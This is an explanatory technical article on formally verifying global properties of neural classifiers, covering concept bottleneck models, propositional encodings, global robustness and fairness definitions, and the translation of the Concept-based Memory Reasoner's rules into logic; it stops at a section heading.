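# Formal verification of global properties of neural classifiers

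## What it means to prove something about every input

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes, for instance photographs of faces into "wavy hair" and "not wavy hair". Most image classifiers are neural networks, which perform a long series of arithmetic operations using numerical parameters learned from examples. An engineer cannot tell from reading these parameters what the network will output for a new photograph. Formal verification tries to answer such questions by mathematical proof. A global property is a requirement that the output must meet for every admissible input, including inputs unlike the training examples.

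Suppose a face classifier must never output "wavy hair" for a face that it has also labelled bald. In *Interpretable Concept-Based Memory Reasoning*, Debot, Giannini and colleagues (2024) proved that this holds for a classifier trained on CelebA, a collection of more than 200,000 celebrity photographs with 40 yes/no attributes each. Suppose an engineer instead tests the classifier on 10,000 photographs and finds no violation. If they are a random sample of what the classifier will meet in use, she can be 95% confident that the violation rate is below about 3 in 10,000. At a million faces a day, that still allows for about 300 violations daily, and the bound does not apply to photographs from other sources. A proof over all cases rules out violations entirely, whatever the source of the photographs.

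*Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) uses the usual formulation, in which a verifier is given a network f, a set X of admissible inputs and a condition ψ on outputs, and must decide whether ψ(f(x)) holds for every x in X. In practice, the verifier searches for a counterexample, an x in X whose output violates ψ, and proves the property by showing that none can exist.

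A colour photograph of 64 by 64 pixels consists of 12,288 numbers with 256 possible values each, so X is too large to check one photograph at a time. A verifier has to reason about whole regions of X at once, or use a coarser description of the input that has few enough cases to count.

### Concepts as a coarser description

A concept is a yes/no attribute with a human name, such as "bald", that a model predicts before giving its final answer. In a concept bottleneck model, the final answer depends only on those predictions. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) introduced the name and traced the idea back to face and animal recognition systems of 2009. The paper's models have the form f(g(x)), where the concept encoder g is a neural network that maps the raw input x to concepts, and the task predictor f maps the concepts to the final class. In the paper's bird experiment,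 g predicted 112 attributes, such as wing colour and beak shape, from a photograph, and f used them to pick one of 200 species.

The best bottleneck model was slightly less accurate on birds, getting 19.9% of the species wrong, against 17.5% for an ordinary network. On a second task, grading arthritis from knee x-rays, the bottleneck model did slightly better than the ordinary network. The bigger drawback is that people have to label the concepts on the training images, and *Zero-shot Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) still lists this among the main challenges for such models.

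Koh and colleagues wanted a radiologist to be able to correct a concept ("that is not a bone spur") and watch the prediction change. Their design is also attractive for verification because, if the encoder passes on only a yes or no for each of k concepts, the task predictor has just 2^k possible inputs, however many photographs exist. The CelebA check uses twelve concepts, which give 4,096 combinations. The classifier in that check, the Concept-based Memory Reasoner, is not a pure bottleneck, because a neural network also uses the photograph to select which of a few logical rules to apply. The number of cases is still finite, at 4,096 times the number of rules.

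This counting works only if each concept is either yes or no. Two of the three training schemes that Koh and colleagues tried feed real-valued scores to the task predictor, which leaves no finite list of cases to check. The requirement also concerns the encoder's label, so if the encoder misses a bald head, the rule about bald faces does not apply to that photograph and "wavy hair" does not violate it.

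### Why most verification has been local

Most work on verifying neural networks has aimed at local properties, which constrain the output only near one given input. The standard example is local robustness, which holds at a correctly classified photograph x₀ if every x within distance ε of x₀ gets the same class. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes one such benchmark on small colour photographs, in which every colour value may shift by at most 1/255, roughly one brightness step. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (Athavale, Teuber and colleagues, 2026) and *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) both still describe local robustness as the usual target.

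One reason is that the right answer is known near a labelled photograph. Boetius and Leue (2023), in *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties*, point out that this fixed reference lets a verifier recognise a violation from a single run of the network. Far from any labelled photograph there is no reference class, so a verifier has to compare two runs to check a property such as global robustness, which requires that no small change to any input changes the answer. In this simple form, global robustness is also useless as a requirement, because small steps connect any photograph to any other, and only a classifier that gives the same answer to every input could meet it.

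The requirement about bald faces needs one run and no reference label, but it is hard to state over pixels. Somebody would have to define "bald" as a set of pixel values, and that definition would already be a baldness detector. Geng, Le and colleagues (2022) make the general point in *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* that writing a proper specification over the raw input is no easier than programming the task by hand. Global properties have existed for years in settings where the raw inputs are already meaningful. The standard case is ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small networks that issue turn advice to aircraft to avoid collisions. Its five inputs describe the state of the aircraft, and *A General Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning* (2025) classes its ten properties as global, stated over quantities like the distance and angle to the intruding aircraft.

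Verifying global robustness also takes more computation. According to Athavale and colleagues, local tools handle networks with thousands of neurons, while the previous state of the art for global robustness handled 15 ReLU neurons (a common kind that outputs its input if it is positive and zero otherwise). Their own tool handles 500. Part of that gap exists because verifying global robustness requires comparing two runs of the network, which a rule about bald faces does not.

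A local proof can guarantee very little. Geng and colleagues found that 0% of the test images in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, lie inside the regions that one could verify around the training images. Misclassified variants of a training image tend to be closer to it than any genuine test image is, so the provable region has to stop short of the inputs that matter.

Concepts provide the missing vocabulary. *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models* (Mangal, Narodytska et al., 2024) builds a specification language on this idea. One of its examples requires that an image with the concepts "metallic" and "wheels" but without "ears" be classified as a truck or a car. This rule has the same form as the one about bald faces, and both translate directly into logic.

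### Propositional logic

Propositional logic deals with statements that are either true or false. A propositional variable stands for one such statement. Take a toy classifier with two concepts and one output:

- b: the encoder labels the face bald
- e: the encoder labels the face as wearing earrings
- y: the classifier outputs "wavy hair"

Connectives combine variables into formulas. ¬b ("not b") is true when b is false. b ∧ e ("and") is true when both are true, b ∨ e ("or") when at least one is, and b ⊕ e ("exclusive or") when exactly one is. b ↔ e is true when the two have the same truth value. The implication b → e ("if b, then e") is false only when b is true and e is false, so it is true whenever b is false. This is the right reading here because a face without the label "bald" cannot break a rule about bald faces.

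An assignment is one choice of true or false for every variable. Three variables have 2³ = 8 assignments, and a truth table lists them all. Suppose the toy classifier outputs "wavy hair" exactly when the face has earrings and is not bald. The formula T for this behaviour is y ↔ (e ∧ ¬b), and the property P is b → ¬y. The last column is for a worse classifier, T′, that uses only earrings. In the table, 1 means true and 0 means false.

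| b | e | y | T: y ↔ (e ∧ ¬b) | P: b → ¬y | T′: y ↔ e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

T is true in four rows of the table, which are the situations that can arise when this classifier runs. T entails P if P is true in every assignment that makes T true, and P is true in all four of these rows. P is false in two other rows, but neither can arise when the classifier runs.

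T′ does not entail P. In the last row, the face is bald, has earrings, and gets the output "wavy hair", so T′ is true and P is false. An assignment like this, called a countermodel, disproves the entailment and identifies a combination of concepts for the engineer to examine. Boetius and Leue reserve the word counterexample for a concrete input on which the network breaks the property. A countermodel over concepts specifies only the labels that such an input would have to receive.

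T entails P exactly when no assignment makes T true and P false, which means that no assignment satisfies T ∧ ¬P. For the toy classifier, ¬P is equivalent to b ∧ y, so a counterexample would need both b and y to be true. But if b is true, e ∧ ¬b is false, so T forces y to be false, which is a contradiction. This proves the entailment without checking all eight assignments. The reformulation is useful because SAT solvers, programs that search for a satisfying assignment or prove that none exists, take questions in this form.

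Debot and colleagues used a slow method, which they call a "naive model checker". In most of computer science, model checking means exploring how a system such as a communication protocol can move from state to state over time. Their classifier has no such sequence of states, so checking it means going through the assignments that make the learned formula true and confirming that the property holds in each, as with the table above. Each additional variable doubles the number of rows. This is manageable with 12 concepts but infeasible with the 112 bird attributes, where the table would have about 5 × 10³³ rows.

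### Soundness, completeness and over-approximation

A truth table always gives the right answer about a formula. Many verification methods give up part of that guarantee for speed, and the terms "sound" and "complete" describe which part. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) defines a verifier as sound if every property it declares true is true, and complete if it declares every true property true. Boetius and Leue instead use "completeness" for a guarantee that the verifier terminates. Under the first definitions, testing is complete but unsound if "no violation found" counts as a verdict of "true", because every true property passes, but so do many false ones.

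Soundness is the first requirement of verification. The competition that Kaulen and colleagues run reflects this in its scoring, which awards 10 points for a correct verdict and none for "unknown", and deducts 150 for a wrong one. Verifiers are often incomplete because complete ones need time that grows exponentially, as *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) notes.

The usual compromise is over-approximation, which replaces the set of the network's possible behaviors with a larger set that is easier to compute, then proves the property for all of the larger set. Athavale and colleagues give an example small enough to check by hand. Two inputs x₁ and x₂ range between 0 and 1. One ReLU neuron receives x₁ + x₂, another receives x₁ − x₂, and the output is the sum of the two neurons. The true output always lies between 0 and 2. Their method cannot represent the bend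 of the second neuron exactly, so it substitutes a straight band wide enough to contain it. At x₁ = x₂ = 1 that neuron outputs 0, but the band allows 1, so the computed range for the output is 0 to 3.

With that range, one can prove that the output never exceeds 3, and the proof is valid because the range contains every value the network can produce. One cannot prove that the output never exceeds 2.2, although that is also true. The method is still sound, since it never proves a false bound, but it is no longer complete, since it cannot prove every true one.

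A formula T can over-approximate a classifier in the same way. Suppose every combination of concepts and output that the network can produce satisfies T, but T also allows combinations that no photograph can produce. If T entails P, then P holds for the network. If the check instead returns a countermodel, it may be spurious, meaning that T allows it but the network never produces it. For example, there may be no photograph in which this encoder detects both "bald" and "earrings". A truth table cannot reveal this, because it shows exactly which combinations T allows but contains no information about photographs.

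Soundness is also relative to a description of the network. Szász and colleagues stress that verifiers analyze the network's mathematical definition, with exact arithmetic, while the deployed network rounds its numbers and may behave differently.

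## Stating the property to be proved

A verifier proves the formula it receives, even if that formula isn't what the engineer meant. The rule about bald faces is short enough to check by eye, but longer requirements are easier to get right if they follow a known pattern. In the table below, a and b are single concepts, A is any combination of concepts, and y is a class output. A prime marks the same quantity in a second run of the classifier.

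| Template | Formula | Example | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual exclusion | ¬(y₁ ∧ y₂) | never output both "straight hair" and "wavy hair" | 1 |
| Implication between attributes | a → b | a face with the label "goatee" also has the label "beard" | 1 |
| Prohibition | A → ¬y | never output "wavy hair" for a bald face | 1 |
| Obligation | A → y | always output "vehicle" for something metallic with wheels and no ears | 1 |
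| Class hierarchy | y₁ → y₂ | whatever is a "song sparrow" is also a "sparrow" | 1 |
| Monotonicity | (¬a ∧ a′ ∧ all other concepts equal) → (y → y′) | adding "bone spur" never removes the grade "severe" | 2 |
| Irrelevance | (all other concepts equal) → (y ↔ y′) | adding or removing "earrings" never changes the answer "young" | 2 |

A single run can violate any of the first five properties. The 2025 overview *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* would class them as domain-specific properties, which depend on the presumed meaning of the data. Some of them hold by construction. For example, a classifier that outputs only its highest-scoring class always satisfies mutual exclusion, while a model with a separate yes/no output for each class is not guaranteed to. An implication between attributes constrains the concept encoder rather than the task predictor, so engineers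 often assume it as a background constraint instead of proving it.

Monotonicity and irrelevance need two runs of the classifier, because one output cannot show whether a concept mattered. Expressing them in propositional logic requires two copies of the classifier's formula, one over b, e and y and the other over b′, e′ and y′, which must agree on every concept except the one under test. The toy classifier y ↔ (e ∧ ¬b) is monotone in earrings because adding them never removes "wavy hair". Baldness is relevant to it, since a face with earrings loses "wavy hair" when the label "bald" is added. The worse classifier, y ↔ e, passes the irrelevance test for baldness but violates the prohibition b → ¬y. The two requirements conflict, because if a classifier never outputs y for a bald face and baldness never affects its output, it can never output y at all.

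With twelve concepts, two independent copies have 2²⁴, or about 17 million, pairs of assignments. Since the copies share the other eleven concepts, only 2¹¹ = 2,048 pairs remain for each concept under test. (In the Concept-based Memory Reasoner the two runs may also select different rules, which limits the templates that its rulebook can prove.)

### Global robustness and global fairness

The verification literature calls a property that compares several runs a hyperproperty, and one that a single pair of runs can refute a 2-safety property. The two best-known examples are global robustness and global fairness, and Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues (2024), in *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence*, give the usual definitions of both. A classifier f is globally robust for a distance ε if, for all inputs x and x′,

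‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε → class(f(x)) = class(f(x′)).

For global fairness, each input splits into sensitive attributes x_s, such as gender, and the remaining attributes x_n. The classifier is globally fair if, for all x and x′,

(‖x_n − x′_n‖ ≤ ε ∧ x_s ≠ x′_s) → class(f(x)) = class(f(x′)).

With ε = 0, this is the irrelevance template applied to a sensitive attribute. Boetius and Leue call this case dependency fairness and consider it too simple a criterion. A developer can satisfy it by withholding the attribute from the network, but the remaining inputs may still act as proxies for the attribute.

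Only a constant classifier can meet the plain definition of robustness, because small steps connect all photographs. A photograph that the classifier labels "wavy hair" can be turned into one that it labels "not wavy hair" in at most 255 steps, each changing every colour value by at most one level. The class must change at some step, and the photographs on either side of that step violate global robustness for ε = 1/255. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Global Robustness Verification Networks*, make the same objection to an earlier definition, which inputs near the boundary between two classes always violate.

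Global fairness has the same defect when ε is above zero and the other attributes are continuous, because a chain of small steps can lead from one class to the other while switching the sensitive attribute back and forth. The requirement that flipping any one concept must leave the class unchanged also has this defect, because single flips connect all 4,096 assignments of twelve concepts. Requiring only that one particular concept be irrelevant avoids the defect, because flipping that concept connects the assignments only in separate pairs.

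Sun and colleagues changed both the definition and the network. They look for regions of the input space that are suspiciously small and isolated, or that protrude into another class, and treat these as the places where adversarial examples occur. Finding these regions requires checking every pattern of active and inactive neurons, and a layer of ten ReLU neurons has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 patterns. Their "Sliding Door Network" arranges neurons in groups and treats only one active and one inactive group specially, so ten neurons in five groups give 31 patterns. The drawbacks are an unusual architecture and a definition that depends on how small a region must be to count as suspicious. The other repairs still compare two runs but exempt some of the inputs near a boundary.

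### A reject class

Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, give the classifier an extra output, ⊥, which means "no prediction". Two inputs within distance ε must then get the same class unless at least one of them gets ⊥. The rejected inputs form a strip that keeps inputs of different classes more than ε apart.

The network computes ⊥ along with its other outputs. Let K_i be an upper bound on how much the score of class i can change per unit of change in the input (a bound on its Lipschitz constant), and let class j have the highest score. The score of ⊥ is

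y_⊥ = max over i ≠ j of (y_i + (K_i + K_j)ε).

This allows for the worst change within ε, in which the rival gains K_iε and the winner loses K_jε. Suppose the winner scores 5, its only rival scores 3, and both constants are 2. At ε = 0.3, y_⊥ is 3 + 4 × 0.3 = 4.2, which is below 5, so the prediction stands. At ε = 0.6, y_⊥ is 5.4, which is above 5, so the network rejects the input.

An accepted input has no differently classified neighbour within ε. To get global robustness for a distance ε, Leino and colleagues build the network with ε/2. If two accepted inputs of different classes lay within ε of each other, their midpoint would be within ε/2 of both and would have to belong to both classes, which is impossible.

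Leino and colleagues bound each K by multiplying the largest factors by which each layer can stretch a change in its input. For a normally trained network on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, this bound is about 12 million, and the true constant is nearly as large. Such a network would reject essentially every input, so they count ⊥ as a wrong answer during training, which lowers the bound to 15.8.

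Their CIFAR-10 network has six convolutional and two fully connected layers. With ε = 36/255, equivalent to changing one colour value by 36 levels, it classified 58.4% of the test images correctly without rejecting them, which is its verified accuracy. Ignoring rejections, it classified 77.0% correctly, compared with 85.7% for a normally trained network. Verified accuracy was 95.7% on the MNIST digits at ε = 0.3, but only 62.8% at ε = 1.58, and 22.4% on Tiny-ImageNet, a harder set of photographs. Training on CIFAR-10 took about an hour and a half, and checking the whole test set took 0.4 seconds. The accuracy figures are essential to the result because a network that rejects every input also satisfies the definition.

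The construction is mathematically sound, but an implementation of it may not be. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, showed that an attacker could exploit earlier implementations in certain circumstances. They also point out that the usual algorithm for estimating a layer's stretch factor does not guarantee an upper bound. They wrote their own certifier in Dafny, a programming language with built-in proof checking, and proved its code correct.

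### Robustness for confident predictions

Athavale and colleagues (2024) leave the classifier as it is and weaken the requirement. Let conf(f(x)) be the highest of the class probabilities that the network outputs, and let κ be a threshold. For all pairs x and x′ that the plain definition would compare, they require

conf(f(x)) > κ → class(f(x)) = class(f(x′)).

Pairs of inputs close to a decision boundary no longer count as violations if the network's confidence is low for both inputs. The same formula can express robustness or fairness, depending on which pairs it compares.

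One way to check this property is to place two copies of the network side by side, treat them as one larger network, and use the existing verifier Marabou to search for a pair of inputs that violates the property. Marabou cannot handle softmax, the function that turns scores into probabilities, so the method approximates it with straight segments. For n classes, the approximation error can reach about (n − 2)/(√(n − 1) + 1)², which is 0 for two classes, 0.17 for three and 0.5 for ten. A proof for threshold κ requires running the check at κ minus this error, so the method suits networks with two to five classes.

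Athavale and colleagues tested networks of up to 50 neurons on four tables of personal data: German Credit (credit risk), Adult (income), Law School (bar exam results) and COMPAS (the risk that a defendant will reoffend). The German Credit network proved globally robust above a confidence of 0.75, a threshold that a binary search found in 45 seconds. The fairness results were mixed:

| Network | Sensitive attribute | Threshold κ | Result | Time |
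|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | gender | 0.5 | proved | 10 s |
| German Credit | age | 0.5 | proved | 11 s |
| COMPAS | gender | 0.5 | counterexample | 7 s |
| COMPAS | ethnicity | 0.99 | counterexample | 26 s |
| COMPAS | ethnicity | 0.999 | proved | 171 min |

The last proof covers only predictions that the COMPAS network makes with confidence above 0.999. The counterexample at 0.99 had to be rechecked because of the approximation, and the network's real confidence on it was 0.969. Whether the property holds between 0.969 and 0.999 remains open.

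The Adult and Law School networks passed the robustness check at confidence thresholds above 0.5. With two classes, the higher probability is never below 0.5, so a threshold just above that exempts almost no inputs. By the argument about small steps, a network that passes at such a threshold must be close to constant wherever those steps connect the inputs. The Adult network's 77% accuracy fits this, since about 76% of the people in the dataset earn $50,000 or less. A network can also pass vacuously by never being confident, as Athavale and colleagues warn.

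Athavale and colleagues (2026) relax their earlier definition further. They found that even networks that seem secure could fail the older version, because it does not allow a confident prediction to change to a low-confidence prediction of another class. The new version requires two predictions to agree only if both are confident, which makes sense if a person reviews the low-confidence cases.

The 2026 tool TwoSafe also tracks the difference between the two runs directly. In the two-neuron example of over-approximation, the computed output range was 0 to 3, which alone would allow two runs to differ by 3. But if the inputs differ by at most 0.1 in each coordinate, the sum or difference that each neuron receives changes by at most 0.2. A ReLU never enlarges a change, so the outputs differ by at most 0.4. TwoSafe handles wide networks of 500 neurons, deeper ones with six layers of 50, and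 up to 561 inputs. Its test cases include a particle classifier from CERN and an activity recogniser for wearable devices.

### The smallest safe confidence

With a fixed threshold, the engineer has to guess which value of κ will work. *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness* (Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen, 2024) computes the smallest value that works. It defines confidence as the gap between the score of the predicted class and the next highest score, which avoids softmax. Its tool, VHAGaR, handles small changes to all pixels, changes in brightness or contrast, black squares, altered patches, shifts and rotations.

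The smallest safe confidence is the lowest δ such that the perturbation cannot change the class of any input with confidence δ or more. Optimisation solvers cannot directly handle a condition that must hold for every input, so VHAGaR searches for the most confident input whose class the perturbation can change. That input's confidence differs from the smallest safe confidence only by the computer's rounding precision.

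VHAGaR encodes two copies of the network as a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables can only be 0 or 1. These variables record whether each ReLU neuron is active, and solving time can grow exponentially with their number. VHAGaR reduces that number by using what the two copies have in common. For example, if the perturbation blackens one pixel, every first-layer neuron that does not receive this pixel behaves identically in both copies and needs only one variable. VHAGaR also begins by attacking many images at once to give the solver a good starting point. The solver keeps lower and upper bounds throughout, so the user gets a valid interval even after stopping it early.

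Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen gave each search up to three hours. The table shows some of their results, averaged over classes. Confidence is given as a percentage of the highest value any input can reach.

| Data and network size | Perturbation | Smallest safe confidence | Highest in the dataset | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2,077 neurons | 5 × 5 black square near the centre | 18–19% | 42% | 2.4 min |
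| MNIST, 2,077 neurons | every pixel by up to 0.05 | 25% | 42% | 4.9 min |
| MNIST, 2,077 neurons | rotation by 10° | 79% | 42% | 1.6 min |
| MNIST, 550 neurons | every pixel by up to 0.05 | 23–44% | 30% | 180 min |
| Fashion-MNIST, 550 neurons | 5 × 5 black square in the corner | 17% | 46% | 2.9 min |
| CIFAR-10, 664 neurons | 5 × 5 black square in the corner | 15–18% | 43% | 26 min |

The dataset column shows how useful each bound is. For the black square near the centre, the guarantee covers MNIST images with a confidence between 19% and 42%. For the rotation, it typically covers none, because no real digit has a confidence near 79%. Such a high bound may come from an input that looks like noise, since the search includes every possible image. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen note that restricting the search to meaningful images would require a formal description of them, which generally does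 not exist.

The comparison with testing is a good argument for doing the proof. Among 70,000 dataset images given the same central black square, the most confident one that changed class had an average confidence of only 5%. An engineer relying on that test would have set the threshold far too low.

The earlier limit of 15 neurons for global robustness applies to the 2024 method of Athavale and colleagues, although their paper mentions networks of up to 50. Most of VHAGaR's networks are much larger, but the sizes are not directly comparable because the two lines of work define confidence differently and use different data.

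### Letting ordinary verifiers compare two runs

All these tools are specialised. Boetius and Leue show how to check a two-run property with a general verifier that only handles single runs. They add two small auxiliary networks, which they build by hand rather than train.

The first auxiliary network generates the inputs to compare. For robustness, it receives an arbitrary input x and a vector τ of small changes, and outputs x together with x + τ, clipped to the permitted range. Two copies of the classifier process this pair. The second auxiliary network receives the inputs and outputs of both copies and computes a number that is negative exactly when they violate the property. If corresponding scores may differ by at most ε, this number is ε minus the largest difference between them. Together, these parts form one large network, and the verifier checks whether a single run of it can produce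 a negative output.

Standard network components are enough for this. A ReLU can compute a maximum, because max(a, b) = ReLU(a − b) + b, and minimums and absolute values can be built from maximums. An "or" between two conditions becomes a maximum and an "and" becomes a minimum, so the reject-class definition can be encoded the same way. Dependency fairness needs one copy of the classifier for each value of the sensitive attribute, so the combined network becomes large when the attribute has many values, such as age in years.

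Boetius and Leue name α,β-CROWN as a verifier that already accepts such combined networks, but they leave experiments to future work, so their construction shows what a general verifier can express and not how large a network it can handle. Work on dedicated methods continues with *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026), which again takes global robustness as its main example.

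### Common errors in the formula

The easiest mistake is to write an implication backwards, usually because of the word "only". "Output 'wavy hair' only for faces with earrings" means y → e. The reverse, e → y, requires the classifier to output "wavy hair" for every face with earrings. The toy classifier satisfies the first formula but violates the second, because a bald face with earrings does not get "wavy hair". Rewriting a formula as its contrapositive does not change its meaning, so b → ¬y and y → ¬b are equivalent.

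A property can also be true because its premise never occurs. If a background constraint rules out faces that are both bald and blond, then "if bald and blond, never output 'wavy hair'" and "if bald and blond, always output 'wavy hair'" both hold for every classifier. Before a proof of A → ¬y is trusted, a second solver query should check whether any admissible assignment makes A true. For the confidence-based properties, the equivalent check is whether realistic inputs ever exceed the threshold.

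Boetius and Leue's own monotonicity formula contains a subtler error, a missing "all else equal" condition. The formula is meant to require that an output not increase when feature i increases. As printed, it compares every pair of input vectors in which the second has an equal or higher value of feature i, even if their other features differ. When two vectors have the same value of feature i, the formula applies in both orders, so neither output may exceed the other and the two must be equal. The output could then depend only on feature i. Making the first auxiliary network copy all other features from one vector to the other fixes this.

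Formulas meant to require exactly one class often require only at most one. The formula ¬(y₁ ∧ y₂) ∧ ¬(y₁ ∧ y₃) ∧ ¬(y₂ ∧ y₃) rules out any two of three classes together, but it is also true when the classifier outputs no class. "Exactly one" needs the additional condition y₁ ∨ y₂ ∨ y₃. Without it, a classifier that sometimes outputs no class can satisfy the property to be proved. If the "at most one" formula is instead used as an assumption about the model, it admits cases with no class, which can produce spurious countermodels. Chaining exclusive ors does not express "exactly one" either, since y₁ ⊕ y₂ ⊕ y₃ is true when all three outputs are true.

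## Turning a memory of learned rules into a formula

The toy classifier came with a formula T that describes it, but a trained classifier usually has no such formula because its task predictor is a neural network with thousands of real-valued weights. Debot and colleagues designed the Concept-based Memory Reasoner (CMR) so that its last step is plain logic. Once its neural selector has chosen a rule for the photograph, the answer depends only on that rule and the concept labels.

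### The parts of the model

CMR consists of a concept encoder, a rule selector, a rulebook and a task predictor. The encoder gives each concept a probability, for example 0.8 for "earrings", and a threshold at 0.5 turns this into a yes-or-no label. The rule selector is a neural network that gives the rules in the rulebook weights that add up to 1. The rulebook is the same for every photograph. The task predictor has no learned parameters and outputs "yes" if the concept labels satisfy a given rule.

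In probabilities, with x for the photograph, c for the concept labels, r for the rule and y for the output, the model is

p(y, r, c | x) = p(y | c, r) · p(r | x) · p(c | x).

The factor p(y | c, r) does not contain x, so the photograph can affect the answer only by changing the labels or the choice of rule. A proof that covers all labels and all rules therefore covers all photographs.

Every rule is a conjunction in which each concept has one of three roles. A concept with the positive role (P) must be present, a concept with the negative role (N) must be absent, and an irrelevant concept (I) has no effect. The toy classifier's condition e ∧ ¬b gives "earrings" the role P and "bald" the role N. In one rule that CMR learned from CelebA,

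Black_Hair ← ¬Arched_Eyebrows ∧ ¬Blond_Hair ∧ ¬Blurry,

three of the twelve concepts have the role N and the other nine are irrelevant. Twelve concepts allow 3¹² = 531,441 different rules. If every concept is irrelevant, the rule has no conditions and is always true. A single rule cannot express "earrings or bangs", so the model needs two rules for that and a selector that picks the right one.

A model with several outputs has a separate rulebook for each. The CelebA model has three outputs ("black hair", "male" and "wavy hair"), and the published version with twelve concepts lists three rules for each.

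### How the model learns the roles

Training adjusts parameters in small steps, which a choice among three roles does not allow. CMR therefore stores each rule as a list of numbers (100 in the CelebA experiments), and a small decoder network converts this list into three probabilities per concept, one for each role. Suppose the decoder gives "earrings" a probability of 0.7 for positive, 0.1 for negative and 0.2 for irrelevant. The condition on earrings then counts as 0.7 + 0.2 = 0.9 true for a face with earrings and 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3 true for a face without them. Multiplying these values over all concepts gives a degree of truth for the whole rule, which training can raise or lower gradually.

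Training for accuracy alone would leave some roles undetermined. If every face that uses a certain rule wears earrings, the positive role and the irrelevant role lead to the same predictions. Debot and colleagues add a term to the training objective that settles such cases. For each training example with the correct answer "yes", a concept contributes a factor of 1 if its role matches its label, 0.5 if it is irrelevant, and 0 if its role contradicts its label. When all the examples that use a rule have earrings, the positive role is best because it contributes 1 each time, while the irrelevant role contributes 0.5. When only some have earrings, the positive and negative roles each contribute 0 for some examples, so the irrelevant role is best.

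As a result, a rule has a condition for every concept that is constant across the positive examples that use the rule, even if the prediction does not require that concept. A rule with more conditions is false for more combinations of concepts, so prohibitions become easier to prove and obligations harder.

CMR recovers the correct rules where they are known. In one experiment, the concepts are the ten digits and the colours red and green, and the task is to decide whether a coloured digit is even. In every run, CMR learned one rule per even digit and treated both colours as irrelevant.

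After training, CMR replaces each set of three probabilities with the most likely role, so "earrings" in the example becomes positive. According to Debot and colleagues, the probabilities are usually close to 0 or 1 by then, so the replacement changes little. Verification still requires it, because if the running model kept the probabilities, a rule that the formula treats as false could contribute to the answer. In the example, a missing earring would reduce the rule's truth to 0.3 instead of 0. CMR uses the fixed roles at test time too, so the formula and the running model contain the same rules.

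### The global formula

Let n_R be the number of rules for one output, n_C the number of concepts, s the number of the selected rule, and r_i^(j) the role of concept i in rule j. Debot and colleagues describe the whole task predictor with one formula:

y ↔ ⋁_{j=1…n_R} [ (s = j) ∧ ⋀_{i=1…n_C} ( (r_i^(j) = I) ∨ ( (r_i^(j) = P → c_i) ∧ (r_i^(j) = N → ¬c_i) ) ) ]

The large ⋁ and ⋀ mean "or" and "and" over many terms. The output is "yes" exactly when the selector has chosen a rule j for which every concept is irrelevant, present as required, or absent as required.

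This is not yet a propositional formula, because r_i^(j) and s are not true-or-false variables. The translation takes three steps.

1. Evaluate the roles, which are constants after training. If concept 1 has the role P, then "r = I" is false, "r = P → c₁" reduces to c₁, and "r = N → ¬c₁" is true because its premise is false. Only c₁ remains. A negative role leaves ¬c₁ in the same way, and an irrelevant concept drops out.
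2. Replace each expression "s = j" with a new propositional variable s_j, which is true if the selector has chosen rule j.
3. Add the condition that exactly one of the variables s_j is true. The number s could only have one value, but nothing in the new variables guarantees this.

The paper's example has two concepts and two rules. Concept 1 is positive in both rules, while concept 2 is irrelevant in rule 1 and negative in rule 2. Rule 1 is therefore c₁, rule 2 is c₁ ∧ ¬c₂, and the translation gives

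T = (s₁ ⊕ s₂) ∧ (y ↔ (s₁ ∧ c₁) ∨ (s₂ ∧ c₁ ∧ ¬c₂)).

Only eight of the 32 assignments to the five variables satisfy T. T allows two ways to select a rule and four combinations of concepts, and these determine y. The last three columns of the table show whether three candidate properties hold for each assignment.

| Selected rule | c₁ | c₂ | y | y → c₁ | c₁ → y | y → ¬c₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
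| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The property y → c₁ is true in all eight rows, so T entails it. By contraposition, the model never outputs "yes" when concept 1 is absent. The obligation c₁ → y fails in the last row, where rule 2 gives "no" because concept 2 is present. The property y → ¬c₂ fails when both concepts are present and the selector chooses rule 1, which does not depend on concept 2. The weaker obligation (c₁ ∧ ¬c₂) → y holds because both rules are true when concept 1 is present and concept 2 is absent.

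T allows any rule to be selected for any combination of concepts. It therefore entails a prohibition A → ¬y exactly when A makes every rule false, and an obligation A → y exactly when A makes every rule true. In the example, T permits either output when both concepts are present. The trained selector may always choose the same rule for such photographs, but T does not encode which rule the selector chooses. T therefore over-approximates the model, and some of its countermodels may be spurious.

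### Exactly one selected rule

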